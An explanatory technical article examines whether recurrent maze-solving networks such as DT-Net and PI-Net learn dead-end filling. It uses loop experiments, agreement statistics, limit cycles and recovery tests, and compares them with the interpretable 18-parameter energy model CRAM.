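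Such a test would also need several trained networks. Garriga-Alonso trained his own, while Knutson and colleagues used the published one. Networks of the same design can differ greatly after training. When Esteves and colleagues trained ten networks with DT-Net's design, average accuracy on 59×59 mazes was 91%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Nine nearly perfect networks and one that almost always fails would give roughly these figures. One network's intermediate outputs are therefore weak evidence about how another network works.

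Even a perfect match in the order of erasure would describe only the output. $P$ reduces 128 numbers per pixel to two scores, so very different states can produce the same picture. For example, Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net's state alternated between two points in 98 of 100 mazes of size 59×59, but its answers remained correct.

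## How closely do the outputs match dead-end filling, with and without loops?

Dead-end filling gets every maze with a loop wrong because it leaves the loop in its output, and its rule determines the exact wrong answer. If a network makes the same mistakes, that is better evidence that it uses dead-end filling than if it only solves the same mazes. When Knutson and colleagues added loops, DT-Net also left them in its output. Across about 143,000 mazes of different sizes and with different numbers of loops, its output was identical to a dead-end-filling program's 98.8% of the time. PI-Net also failed on mazes with loops, but its outputs matched the program's far less often.

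### Adding loops to the mazes

The test mazes came from the maze-dataset package. The function that adds loops, in *maze_dataset.generation.generators*, first builds a perfect maze by randomized depth-first search. It then generates a separate set of passages, connecting each pair of neighbouring nodes with probability $p$, and combines the two sets. This is equivalent to opening each wall left in the perfect maze with probability $p$.

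A 9×9 maze has 16 such walls, so on average the function opens 0.16 of them at $p = 0.01$, 1.6 at $p = 0.1$ and 3.2 at $p = 0.2$. At $p = 1$ it opens all 16, leaving a grid of corridors around single blocks of wall.

Loops also make it harder to define a correct output. In a ring of eight cells, two equally short routes join opposite corners, but the target image shows only one. In the 2024 version of their paper, Knutson and colleagues counted an output as correct only if it matched the target exactly. In the 2026 version, presented at the AAAI conference, they accept any valid shortest path. The new rule is fairer when a network outputs the other shortest route, but it still rejects an output that leaves a whole loop white, because that output is not a path.

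### Accuracy falls as soon as loops appear

Knutson and colleagues ran the pretrained DT-Net for 30 iterations on mazes with increasing percolation $p$. Its accuracy fell steeply as soon as $p$ rose above 0, and PI-Net's curve was nearly identical. Running DT-Net for longer did not change its outputs.

Running the network for more iterations fixes failures on large perfect mazes, which have no loops, but not on mazes with loops. Dead-end filling would explain this difference, because it takes more rounds to fill longer dead branches but can't remove a loop in any number of rounds.

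In a typical wrong answer, the dead branches are black, and the loops and the path are white. Knutson and colleagues make a stronger claim in the 2024 version, that both networks fail on any maze with a loop because they always include the loops in their output. The later version qualifies this for PI-Net, whose outputs have pieces missing.

If DT-Net fails on every maze with a loop and solves every 9×9 maze without one, its accuracy should equal the probability that a maze has no loop, $(1-p)^{(g-1)^2}$. The table lists this probability for three sizes.

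| Percolation $p$ | 9×9 | 19×19 | 29×29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 92% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 44% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 44% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 19% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The published curve drops steeply at first, as the formula predicts, but this is weak evidence for dead-end filling. Any network that solved all perfect mazes and failed on all others would produce the same curve, even one that returned a black image whenever a maze had a loop. DT-Net and PI-Net have nearly the same accuracy curve but often give different outputs.

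The kinds of mazes on which the networks fail are more informative. In the 2024 version, Knutson and colleagues suggest that loops make the task ill-posed, because the networks were trained to find the unique path and a maze with a loop no longer has one. This is true when two routes lead to the goal. But if the loop only branches off the path, just one route from start to goal visits no cell twice, so the task is as well defined as on a perfect maze. They report that the networks fail on those mazes too.

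That failure also suggests that DT-Net does not work like the blind alley filler in Pullen's catalogue, which keeps every route to the goal. A network that worked this way would erase a hanging ring and solve the maze correctly.

### The comparison on 143,000 mazes

Knutson and colleagues wrote a dead-end-filling program and ran it on the same mazes as the networks. They counted an output as agreeing only if it was identical to the program's. DT-Net's 98.8% agreement includes mazes that the network and the program both solved and mazes that they got wrong in the same way.

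Errors shared with dead-end filling are stronger evidence than matches on perfect mazes, where all correct methods give the same answer. On a maze with a loop, a correct solver never matches dead-end filling, because dead-end filling always leaves a loop in its answer and a correct answer has none. A perfect solver would therefore agree with dead-end filling on only 19% of 9×9 mazes at $p = 0.1$ and 3% at $p = 0.2$.

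A network that made errors of its own would be very unlikely to match the rule by luck. A 9×9 maze with one opened wall has 50 open cells. Suppose a network matched the rule on each of them independently with probability $q$. It would match the whole maze with probability $q^{50}$, so

$$q^{50} = 0.988 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.9998$$

which allows about one mismatched cell in 4,000. Real errors tend to cluster, so this isn't an estimate of DT-Net's error rate, but it shows how strict the test is. Larger mazes make it stricter still.

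The 98.8% match rate is an average over the maze sizes and percolation values tested, so the choice of mazes affects it more than sampling error, which is only about 0.03 percentage points with this many mazes. The other 1.2% is about 1,700 mazes. Some of these mismatches may be single wrong pixels, like most of DT-Net's failures on 201×201 mazes.

The agreement holds for mazes whose start is a dead end. DT-Net fails on many perfect mazes with other starts, although dead-end filling solves them. This is one reason Knutson and colleagues conclude only that DT-Net "approximately" learned the algorithm. *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes* (Knutson, 2025) makes the stronger claim that a model trained on mazes without loops "emulates" dead-end filling when given mazes with loops. In a summary of a talk on the joint paper, Knutson and colleagues write that at least one network "may have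 learned" it. The more cautious claims are better supported, because different procedures can produce the same final image.

One such procedure is the corrected form of painting, which also leaves loops white if it outputs undecided cells as white. It can still differ from removal on the corridor that leads to a loop.

If cell c connects a to a ring in the small maze with the path S–a–b–G, removal keeps c open but painting turns it black. In painting, positive paint from both endpoints reaches a and cancels, and negative paint enters c. The ring stays undecided because each of its cells depends on another undecided cell.

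This difference appears when the maze's only loop is joined to the path only by a corridor. If there is a second loop elsewhere, the paint may never settle at the mouth of the corridor, and then both methods leave the corridor white. A 9×9 maze has exactly one opened wall with probability 14% at $p = 0.01$ and 33% at $p = 0.1$, and only some of those loops are joined to the path this way. Such mazes may be too rare in the whole sample to distinguish the two methods using the 98.8% figure, but a separate count on them could do so.

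### PI-Net's partial match

PI-Net had low agreement with dead-end filling on the same mazes. Knutson and colleagues examined its outputs and found that most of the differences were small. The outputs usually looked like dead-end filling, but some stretches of white pixels were missing in large mazes and mazes with many loops. The researchers suggest that PI-Net also learned to approximate dead-end filling, though less successfully than DT-Net.

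The score is low partly because the strict count treats an output with one short gap the same as a completely different image. But the gaps are still hard to reconcile with dead-end filling. A gap in the middle of a corridor creates a new dead end on each side, and the rule would keep erasing from both until it reached the next junctions. It could stop at an output with gaps only if each gap ran exactly from one junction to another.

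PI-Net might therefore use a different procedure that gives similar results, or it might fill dead ends but make some errors. The equation solver could also cause the differences, and it may cause some of PI-Net's errors on large perfect mazes. Counting the matching cells in each maze would show how closely PI-Net's outputs match dead-end filling. Until then, the evidence that PI-Net fills dead ends is a resemblance that the researchers judged by eye, while DT-Net's outputs are identical to the program's on nearly every maze.

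### Could a network score well by copying the maze?

Some mazes with loops are also poor tests. If a maze has no dead ends apart from the start and the goal, dead-end filling returns it unchanged, so a network that copied every open cell into its output would match the rule perfectly.

Such mazes become common as percolation rises, because opening a wall beside a dead end gives it a second exit. A dead end in the interior of the lattice has three closed walls that percolation could open, one on the outer edge has two, and one in a corner has a single wall. The probabilities that they remain dead ends are

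$$(1-p)^3, \quad (1-p)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad 1-p.$$

An interior dead end survives 73% of the time at $p = 0.1$, 12.5% at $p = 0.5$, and 0.1% at $p = 0.9$.

The dead-end start condition makes copying even more successful at high percolation. The package chooses the start after it has opened the walls, and a very open maze may have no dead end to choose. Ivanitskiy and colleagues fitted a formula to predict how often generation succeeds under such conditions. According to the documentation in maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.dataset.maze_dataset_config*, a failure either raises an error or leaves the user with fewer mazes than requested. A test with dead-end starts therefore includes only those very open mazes that still have a dead end. Often they have only one, which becomes the start. Dead-end filling leaves the start open, so in these mazes it fills nothing and a copy of the maze matches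 its output.

DT-Net does not copy every maze, since it erases the dead branches of perfect mazes. A more serious alternative is a network that solves perfect mazes but copies any maze with a loop. To see how well it would score, take a 9×9 maze with a fixed start and goal and three other dead ends, one in a corner, one on the outer edge and one in the interior, none of which share a wall. Opening the walls at random gives these probabilities:

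| Percolation $p$ | No loops | No dead ends left to fill | Both a loop and a dead end to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.1% | under 0.1% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 0.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 3.5% | 93.7% |
| 0.5 | under 0.1% | 32.8% | 67.2% |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | 89.0% | 11.0% |

The alternative network would match dead-end filling whenever the maze had no loops or no dead ends to fill. In this example, the agreement is 19% at $p = 0.1$, 6% at $p = 0.2$ and 33% at $p = 0.5$. It would be lower on larger mazes with more dead ends, because copying matches only if every dead end disappears. With 20 interior dead ends that share no walls, they all disappear 7% of the time at $p = 0.5$.

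Knutson and colleagues plot agreement separately for each combination of size and percolation, and they describe DT-Net's agreement as near perfect. A network that copied mazes with loops would have much lower agreement in the middle of the percolation range. It would also have more mismatches in total. If each combination had 1,000 mazes, as in the paper's accuracy plots, the percentages in the example imply about 1,750 mismatches for this network from just two combinations, 9×9 mazes at $p = 0.1$ and at $p = 0.2$. DT-Net had about 1,700 across all sizes and percolation values.

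Pieces were missing from PI-Net's outputs on mazes with many loops, so a trained network doesn't automatically reproduce a very open maze.

Copying therefore cannot explain DT-Net's result, but the easy mazes probably raise its overall agreement. A better measure would include only mazes with both a loop and a dead end to fill. If these made up half of the 143,000 mazes and accounted for every mismatch, DT-Net's agreement on them would still be 97.6%. If they made up only a fifth, it would be 94%.

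## Where do the networks depart from dead-end filling?

DT-Net no longer closely matches dead-end filling when the start can have several open neighbours. It then fails on more than a quarter of perfect 9×9 mazes, which is the clearest evidence against the match. DT-Net's latent state also usually keeps changing after the output is finished, whereas dead-end filling stops, but this is compatible with the network using dead-end filling. The network can also restore cells that an earlier state had ruled out, which dead-end filling never does. This suggests a different rule that gives the same answers.

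### Starts with several open neighbours

When Knutson and colleagues removed the requirement that mazes start at a dead end, accuracy on 100 perfect 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net, and more iterations didn't help. Chance doesn't explain these drops, since the sampling error is about 4.5 points for DT-Net and 2.4 for PI-Net. PI-Net is closer to dead-end filling than DT-Net on these mazes, although it matches dead-end filling much less often than DT-Net does on mazes with loops.

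The 72% understates the problem. Without the condition, the maze generator picks the start at random from all nodes except the goal and its direct neighbours, so some starts are still dead ends. If a fifth of them were, and DT-Net solved all of those, its accuracy on the remaining mazes would be

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.20}{0.80} = 65\%.$$

For both networks, accuracy falls steadily as the number of open neighbours of the start cell rises from one to four, but it hardly depends on maze size. This suggests that the cause is close to the start, where the number of corridors doesn't grow with the maze. The path in a 99×99 maze is many times longer than in a 9×9 maze, so if errors could arise anywhere along it, the networks would fail far more often on large mazes.

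In the failed 9×9 mazes that Knutson and colleagues show, the wrong pixels are often in the start cell or right next to it, but they found no general pattern. Some outputs are wrong by only one or two pixels, while others lack large parts of the path, and the failed mazes don't look different from the solved ones.

DT-Net may have learned to exempt the start from filling only when it has walls on three sides. If every start in training had three walls, this rule would have worked as well as exempting any coloured square. Under this rule, if a start has two open neighbours, one on the path and one in a dead branch, the network would fill the branch and leave the start with one open neighbour and no exemption. It would then fill the start and erase the path from there towards the goal. If the exemption were weakened rather than missing, the result could be the partial gaps.

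The errors fit poorly with another possible explanation, Garriga-Alonso's painting procedure. Taken literally, it sends positive paint from the start into every corridor, which would leave false corridors white, whereas the large errors that Knutson and colleagues describe are missing pieces of path. The procedure should also fail when the goal has several open neighbours. Knutson and colleagues describe a restriction on the start only, so many of their goals must have had more than one open neighbour, yet DT-Net solved every maze with a dead-end start. In an earlier experiment, Bansal and colleagues moved the end of solved mazes two steps closer to the start. The moved end must have had at least two open neighbours, and networks with recall solved the new mazes within a few iterations.

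The smallest errors may come from the closing part $P$. Dead-end filling keeps or fills whole cells of 2×2 pixels, so it can't produce a single wrong pixel.

Swapping the colours of the two endpoints, which doesn't change the correct answer, would help to separate these explanations. The test would use mazes that DT-Net fails and whose goal is a dead end, so the swap would put the start colour on a cell with three walls.

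| Explanation | Typical error | After the colour swap |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption tied to three walls | Path missing from the start onwards | DT-Net solves the maze |
| Positive paint in every corridor | False corridors left white | DT-Net still fails |
| Fault in the closing part | Wrong pixels only at or beside the start | DT-Net probably solves the maze |

The intermediate outputs could then show whether the fault is in the exemption or in the closing part, $P$. If the exemption is faulty, the path should be complete at some iteration and then shrink from the start. If $P$ is faulty, the rest of the path should stay intact throughout. The swap test also avoids a disagreement about the start's colour, which Schwarzschild describes as red and the captions of Knutson and colleagues describe as green.

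### A latent state that keeps moving

Dead-end filling ends at a fixed point, because once no dead ends remain, another round changes nothing. To check whether a network does the same, researchers measure the residual, which is the distance between one latent state and the next:

$$r_j = \lVert u_{j+1} - u_j \rVert_2$$

The residual is zero at a fixed point. Bansal and colleagues found that it shrank as their networks with recall ran, even when the input was random noise instead of a maze, and concluded that these networks converge to a fixed point. But a residual can shrink and then level off above zero. For example, if the state ends up alternating between two points, the residual levels off at the distance between them.

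Knutson and colleagues found this in DT-Net. They ran it on 100 perfect mazes of each size, all with dead-end starts, and examined the 400 states from iteration 3,001 to 3,400. In some runs the residual settled at a constant above zero, and in others it kept rising and falling. They plotted the states along the three directions in which they varied most. The constant residual came from a state alternating between two points, and the varying one came from a state alternating between two closed curves. Both are limit cycles, in which the state keeps returning to the same set of positions.

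To count these cases without inspecting every plot, they used two Betti numbers, which describe the shape of a cloud of points. For a 9×9 maze, each state consists of 73,728 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 73,728 dimensions. The method grows a ball around every point at the same rate and merges balls that touch. The number $B_0$ counts the separate pieces, and $B_1$ counts the holes that chains of balls enclose. These counts change as the balls grow, from one piece per point at the start to a single piece at the end, so the method counts only features that last over a wide range of ball sizes.

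A fixed point gives one piece with no hole. Two alternating points give two pieces with no holes, and two closed curves give two pieces with one hole each. The table shows how many of DT-Net's 100 runs at each maze size ended in each of these patterns. One other 19×19 run had two pieces and one hole.

| End state | $B_0$ | $B_1$ | 9×9 | 19×19 | 29×29 | 39×39 | 49×49 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
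| Fixed point | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One closed curve | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two points | 2 | 0 | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Two closed curves | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The rarer outcomes are less certain. In the 2024 version of the paper, Knutson and colleagues reported two closed curves in 14 to 25% of runs at sizes above 9×9. The counts depend on how long a feature must last to be counted, which may explain part of the difference between the two versions. Two alternating points are the most common outcome at every size in both versions.

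The outputs are still correct, but the movement makes it harder to stop the network automatically. A program that waits for the residual to fall below a small threshold would never stop on most mazes. Comparing each state with the one two iterations earlier would detect when the state alternates between two points.

The alternation doesn't rule out dead-end filling either. The rule needs one bit per cell, and DT-Net stores 128 numbers at each of a cell's four pixels. Part of the state could record which cells are open and stop changing when the filling is done, while the rest keeps changing. Training doesn't require those other numbers to stop changing.

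One possible cause is overshooting. Near a fixed point $u_\star$, an update multiplies a small deviation from it by some factor $\lambda$, which differs between directions. If $\lambda$ is slightly below −1, each update carries the state to the other side of the fixed point and a little further away, until the network's nonlinear layers limit the growth. The state then jumps between two points on either side. Moving only half of each step would test this:

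$$u_{j+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\,T(u_j, d)$$

This replaces $\lambda$ with $(1+\lambda)/2$, so a factor of −1.1 becomes −0.05 and the deviation quickly disappears. If DT-Net then settled and gave the same output, the alternation would be a side effect of the step size and not part of how the network solves mazes.

Anil and colleagues found limit cycles that would fit this account in one of their own networks. Under plain iteration, the network often entered a cycle and still gave correct outputs. The distance between states in the cycle was only 0.9% of the state's length on 9×9 mazes, 0.49% on 13×13 and 1.5% on 25×25. When they ran the network with Broyden's method, the equation solver that PI-Net uses, it settled into different limit cycles, but its accuracy was almost the same, at 99.97% against 99.98% for plain iteration.

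PI-Net reached a fixed point in all 100 runs at every size, yet it is less accurate than DT-Net on large mazes. Reaching a fixed point is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. The comparison is weaker evidence about the networks themselves, because Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net with plain iteration and PI-Net with Broyden's method, which can find fixed points that plain iteration would move away from. Running each network with both methods would show how much of the difference comes from the solver. This may not be easy, since Anil and colleagues report that networks trained with Broyden's method have difficulty finding fixed points under plain iteration.

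### Recovery from a wrong state

Strict dead-end filling can't undo a mistake, because a filled cell stays filled. If it starts on a perfect maze with some cells already filled, it finds the path as long as every path cell is open. If even one path cell is filled, at most the start and the goal stay open.

Such a rule should fail under the disturbances that Bansal and colleagues introduced on 13×13 mazes. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1, swapped states between mazes, and replaced the state with zeros. The zeros were introduced after iteration 50 according to their main text, but at the first iteration according to their appendix. The table gives the average number of iterations to a solution, with the best accuracy in brackets.

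| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | State from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither recall nor progressive loss | 27.7 (87%) | never (0%) | never (0%) | never (0%) |
| Progressive loss only | 16.9 (95%) | never (0%) | never (0%) | never (0%) |
| Recall only | 23.5 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
| Recall and progressive loss, as in DT-Net | 22.1 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

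A state from another maze is the hardest case for strict filling. By iteration 50 the network has normally solved that other maze, so the state should mark almost everything off the old path as ruled out, including most of the new maze's path. Networks of DT-Net's design still solved every new maze, and needed only about seven more iterations than in an undisturbed run. Progressive loss makes recovery faster and more reliable, even though the half-finished states it uses in training always come from the maze the network is solving.

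Moving the end closer to the start is a much weaker test. The new path lies entirely within the old one, so strict filling would pass too. The old end would become an ordinary dead end, and filling would erase the cells from there back to the new end. Moving the end into a branch that the network had already erased would be far more informative, because the network would have to reopen cells.

The recovery results also fit with path independence (reaching the same end state from any start). Anil and colleagues count a limit cycle as an end state, so DT-Net's alternation doesn't disqualify it. They searched for harmful starting states by using an optimiser to push the end state as far as possible from its usual position. The search found none for the maze network that scored 1.00, whose accuracy on 500 mazes stayed at 100%. Such a search would easily find harmful starting states for strict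 filling.

Their evidence that path independence causes better extrapolation is weaker for mazes than for other tasks. Path independence correlated with accuracy across their maze networks, but they trained networks specifically to raise or lower it only on a task with strings of bits. In that task, raising it improved results on longer strings and lowering it made them worse. Path independence also can't guarantee a correct answer, because a network can reach the same wrong answer from every starting state.

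A network that follows strict filling could not recover like this, so DT-Net must use something else, at least after a disturbance. Letting cells reopen when they have two open neighbours would not fully explain the recovery. If only the start and the goal are open and they are far apart, every other cell has at most one open neighbour, so nothing reopens.

A rule with a little more memory would work. Let each cell $i$ store one bit $b_{i\to j}$ for each open neighbour $j$, which is 1 if there is an endpoint at $i$ or somewhere beyond it, on the side away from $j$. Every round updates all the bits:

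$$b_{i\to j} \leftarrow \max\Big(e_i,\ \max_{k\neq j} b_{k\to i}\Big)$$

Here $k$ runs over the other open neighbours of $i$, and $e_i$ is 1 if $i$ is the start or the goal. The step between $i$ and $j$ belongs in the answer if $b_{i\to j}$ and $b_{j\to i}$ are both 1, because an endpoint then lies in each direction.

In the small maze with the path S–a–b–G and the side branch a–c–d, cell d is a tip, so $b_{d\to c}$ becomes 0 in the first round. In the second round $b_{c\to a}$ becomes 0. Meanwhile, 1s spread from S and G along the path, and after three rounds every bit is correct. The starting values don't matter, because correct values keep spreading from the tips and endpoints.

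If all the bits start at 1, this rule removes d in the first round and c in the second, as dead-end filling does. It also makes the same mistakes on loops. A 1 that enters a ring travels around it and comes back out, so the ring and the corridor leading to it both stay in the answer. The rule therefore gives the same final answer as dead-end filling on any connected maze, and it can also recover from any starting state. It needs at most four bits per cell, far fewer than DT-Net has.

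None of the experiments shows that DT-Net uses this rule. It could, for example, detect places where its state contradicts the walls in the image, reset the cells there to open and start filling again. Moving the end into an erased branch would help distinguish these possibilities. The walls would stay the same and the old path wouldn't cross any of them, so a network that resets cells only when they conflict with the walls would fail to recover.

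Recovery time would also be informative. In an undisturbed run, dead-end filling takes as long as it needs to fill the deepest dead branch. After a disturbance, the rule with directional bits may also have to send information along the whole path from both ends. Recovery should then take longer on mazes with long paths, even if all their dead branches are short. Bansal and colleagues ran a comparable test with a network that had to output, at each position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. They flipped one bit after the network had finished. The network recovered faster when the bit was closer to the end of the string, because fewer outputs depended on it.

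### Matching outputs, matching steps and implementing the rule

Whether DT-Net has learned dead-end filling depends on what "learned" means. The weakest meaning is emulation, which requires only that the final outputs match. DT-Net comes close to this on mazes that start at a dead end, but not on other mazes. Those mazes also have a unique correct answer, which dead-end filling finds, so DT-Net's failures on them are unambiguous departures from the algorithm.

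Matching the algorithm's steps is a stronger requirement. Existing pictures of intermediate outputs make this plausible for undisturbed runs, but they can't distinguish between rules that take the same steps. For example, strict filling and the rule with directional bits remove the same cells in the same order when all the bits start at 1. They behave differently only when they start from other states.

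For a network to implement an algorithm, its updates must also follow the algorithm when someone changes the state. Write $R$ for the one or more rounds of the rule that an iteration performs, and $g$ for a fixed way of reading from the latent state which cells are open. The network implements the rule if

$$g\big(T(u, d)\big) = R\big(g(u)\big)$$

for altered states as well as for those that occur in normal runs. A limit cycle is no obstacle, because $u$ can keep changing while $g(u)$ stays the same. Recovery from another maze's state is an obstacle for strict filling if $g$ reads the cells that the network has ruled out as filled, since $R$ can't reopen them. A version of dead-end filling that corrects itself could still satisfy the equation.

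Knutson and colleagues use a different standard for whether these networks learn an algorithm. They take this to mean "learn a correct and interpretable algorithm that scales to harder problems", and their answer for DT-Net is "partially". If mazes with loops count as harder problems, even a perfect implementation of dead-end filling would not meet this standard, because the algorithm itself fails on them. They acknowledge this difficulty in their limitations, leaving open what it means to learn an algorithm and which changes to the test mazes are reasonable.

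## Can dead-end filling be read from a network's weights?

Researchers have found dead-end filling in the weights of one trained model, CRAM, which has only 18 learned numbers. On perfect mazes, these numbers make CRAM switch off one dead-end cell at a time until only the path is left. DT-Net has 0.78 million weights, and no published work appears to have decoded them.

### DT-Net's undecoded weights

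Researchers' knowledge of DT-Net's method comes from its outputs and latent states. Garriga-Alonso inferred a procedure from output images in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, while Knutson and colleagues compared final outputs and tracked the state over time. Such tests cover only the mazes and states that researchers have tried. An account of the weights would explain the update itself, and so predict what the network does from untested states.

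Most of the weights are in the five 3×3 layers of the repeated block. Because the first layer also takes in the three colour channels of the image, they hold

$$9 \times (131 \times 128 + 4 \times 128 \times 128) = 740{,}736$$

weights. Before anyone could interpret them, they would have to find out what the 128 channels represent.

Two works from October 2026 experimented on the released DT-Net without decoding it. In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) kept the repeated block and retrained only the final part, so that the answer came from an average of its outputs over many iterations.

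*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) reports a more informative test, on 32 mazes of each size. In normal runs, the network solved every 9×9 maze from iteration 25 through 120. When the researchers froze each pixel's state once its output had changed for the last time, which on average was after about six iterations, the network solved none of the mazes.

Dead-end filling would pass this test if the state held only one bit per cell, because a filled cell never has to change again. DT-Net's state may therefore hold something else that neighbouring pixels need later. But the closing part could also have caused the failures, because it reads a patch of the state around each pixel, and the rest of that patch may still be changing. After freezing, 2.9% of the frozen pixels still changed their output. If the researchers froze the whole image of a 9×9 maze, 2.9% is about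 17 of its 576 pixels, and one wrong pixel is enough to fail a maze.

### An energy function with 18 costs

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) introduces CRAM (Compact Reasoning Associative Memory). CRAM has an energy function, a formula that assigns a number to every possible answer, and it solves a puzzle by changing its answer step by step to lower that number. CRAM learns this function from solved puzzles, whereas John Hopfield and David Tank designed such functions by hand in the 1980s.

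In a maze, each cell $i$ has a value $y_i$, which is 1 if the cell is on (part of the answer) and 0 if it is off. Walls are always off, and the start and the goal are always on. The energy adds up a cost for each cell and a cost for each pair of nearby cells:

$$E(y) = \sum_i B(y_i) + \sum_{\{i,j\}} K_{j-i}(y_i, y_j)$$

The second sum runs over pairs in which one cell lies in the 3×3 window around the other. $K_{j-i}$ is a table of four values, one for each combination of on and off in the two cells. It depends only on where $j$ lies relative to $i$, so all parts of the maze share the same tables. A cell has eight neighbours in the window, but four tables are enough because opposite directions can share one. If $j$ is to the right of $i$, then $i$ is to the left of $j$. Four tables of four values and the two values of $B$ make 18 values in total.

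In its general form, CRAM allows each cell to hold a probability instead of a definite value, and adds an entropy term to the energy. That term is zero when every cell is either on or off, as in the maze search.

To decide on a cell, the search needs only the change in energy from switching it on. For a cell away from the edge of the board, this is

$$\Delta_i = a + \sum_{\delta} w_\delta\, y_{i+\delta}$$

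where $\delta$ runs over the eight neighbouring positions, and

$$w_\delta = K_\delta(1,1) - K_\delta(1,0) - K_\delta(0,1) + K_\delta(0,0).$$

The constant $a$ is the change when no neighbour is on. Opposite neighbours have the same $w$, so the 18 parameters reduce to five numbers, few enough for people to read. The cell should be on if $\Delta_i$ is negative and off if it is positive. For dead-end filling, $\Delta_i$ must be negative when two side neighbours are on, but not when only one is. Hoover and colleagues plotted the learned weights as a 3×3 grid and recognised this rule in them.

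### Learning from finished solutions

CRAM's training method, pseudolikelihood, uses only solved mazes. It takes an open cell, hides whether the cell is on the path, and predicts the answer from the correct values of the other cells:

$$\Pr(y_i = 1 \mid \text{all other cells}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta_i}}$$

Training adjusts the costs to raise the probability of the correct value, averaged over the open cells. It doesn't run the search or use half-solved mazes. The costs start at zero, and 20 updates on batches of 64 mazes are enough to train them. This takes 0.13 seconds on one graphics processor.

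A model can learn to fill dead ends without ever seeing a partly filled maze, because the same test works on solved and partly filled mazes. In a solved perfect maze, every path cell between the endpoints has exactly two side neighbours on the path. A cell off the path has at most one, because a second would create a loop. The number of side neighbours that are on therefore separates the two groups completely, and dead-end filling uses the same dividing line in every round.

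A model that relied on diagonal neighbours could classify almost every cell of a solved maze correctly and still leave the tips of straight dead corridors on. Such a tip has one side neighbour and no diagonal neighbours on, whereas a cell beside a straight stretch of path has one side neighbour and two diagonal neighbours on. CRAM's learned costs avoid this problem on the mazes in the test.

The result doesn't require pseudolikelihood. Hoover and colleagues trained the same energy with eleven other methods, including some that run a search during training, and every method solved all the test mazes.

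### Results on Maze-Unique

The test mazes come from Maze-Unique, which Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, made for their own networks. It has 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes of 30×30 cells, all perfect, with an average path length of about 120 cells. Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, checked every maze and confirmed that it has only one shortest path.

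CRAM's search starts with every open cell on. At each move, it picks a random cell that would lower the energy if switched, and switches it. It stops when no switch would lower the energy. CRAM solved all 1,000 test mazes in each of three training runs. Each move switched off one dead-end cell, and no maze took more than 290 moves.

A version with weights set by hand, using only three distinct nonzero values, also solved every maze.

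For comparison, Hoover and colleagues tested seven looped models, the current name for networks that apply the same block repeatedly. "Looped" does not refer to loops in mazes. Except for EqR, the accuracies are averages over three training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Model | Trainable numbers | Test mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) | 27.0 million | 40.0% ± 33.9 |
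| Energy-Based Reasoners (EBR) | 1.8 million | 89.8% ± 6.4 |
| Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) | 6.8 million | 92.2% ± 13.4 |
| Equilibrium Reasoners (EqR) | 0.26 million | 93.0% (published figure) |
| Flow Reasoning Models (FRM) | 8.0 million | 97.3% ± 2.8 |
| Generative Recursive Reasoning (GRAM) | 10.9 million | 98.6% ± 1.3 |
| Tiny Recursive Message Passing (TRMP) | 0.06 million | 99.2% ± 0.3 |
| CRAM, learned | 18 | 100% |
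| CRAM, set by hand | none (3 distinct values) | 100% |

Some of these models depend heavily on luck in training. When Hoover's group trained EqR with the settings in its public code, three runs solved 100%, 99.6% and 0% of the mazes, so the group used the published figure in the table. Hoover's group counts a tenth of the 2.64 million weights that Huang and colleagues report for EqR.

Huang and colleagues deliberately shrank their networks for Maze-Unique because larger ones came close to 100% accuracy, which left little to compare. Their small versions of HRM and TRM solved 0.3% and 44.9% of the mazes, far below the larger versions in the table, so the low scores don't show that perfect mazes are hard for looped models.

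Exact dead-end filling solves every maze in this set, so a run that scores below 100% is doing something else or making errors.

### Why the starting board matters

Simplified costs show how CRAM's search works and why it has to start with every open cell on. In this illustration, which does not use the learned values, each cell that is on costs 1.5, not counting the start and the goal. Each pair of side-by-side cells that are both on costs −1, including pairs with an endpoint. Diagonal neighbours don't count. For a cell with $n$ side neighbours on,

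$$\Delta = 1.5 - n$$

so a cell with no neighbours or one neighbour on should be off, and a cell with two or more should be on. Two costs are therefore enough for dead-end filling.

The small maze from earlier sections has the path S–a–b–G and the side branch a–c–d. The table shows this maze from the full board to the solution, and then what happens if the path cells are switched off too.

| Cells on besides S and G | Cost of cells | Adjacent pairs | Energy |
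|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| a, b (the path) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| b | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The search goes down to the path and stops there, because switching off either path cell would raise the energy. Here the empty board has the same energy as the path. With longer paths it has less. A path with $L$ cells between the endpoints has $L + 1$ adjacent pairs, so its energy is

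$$1.5L - (L+1) = 0.5L - 1.$$

The empty board has energy 0 if the endpoints aren't next to each other. With 120 cells between the endpoints, the path has energy 59. If the maze also has 290 cells off the path, the search starts from the full board at energy 204, and each of its 290 moves lowers the energy by 0.5, down to 59. The search then stops, although the empty board has much lower energy.

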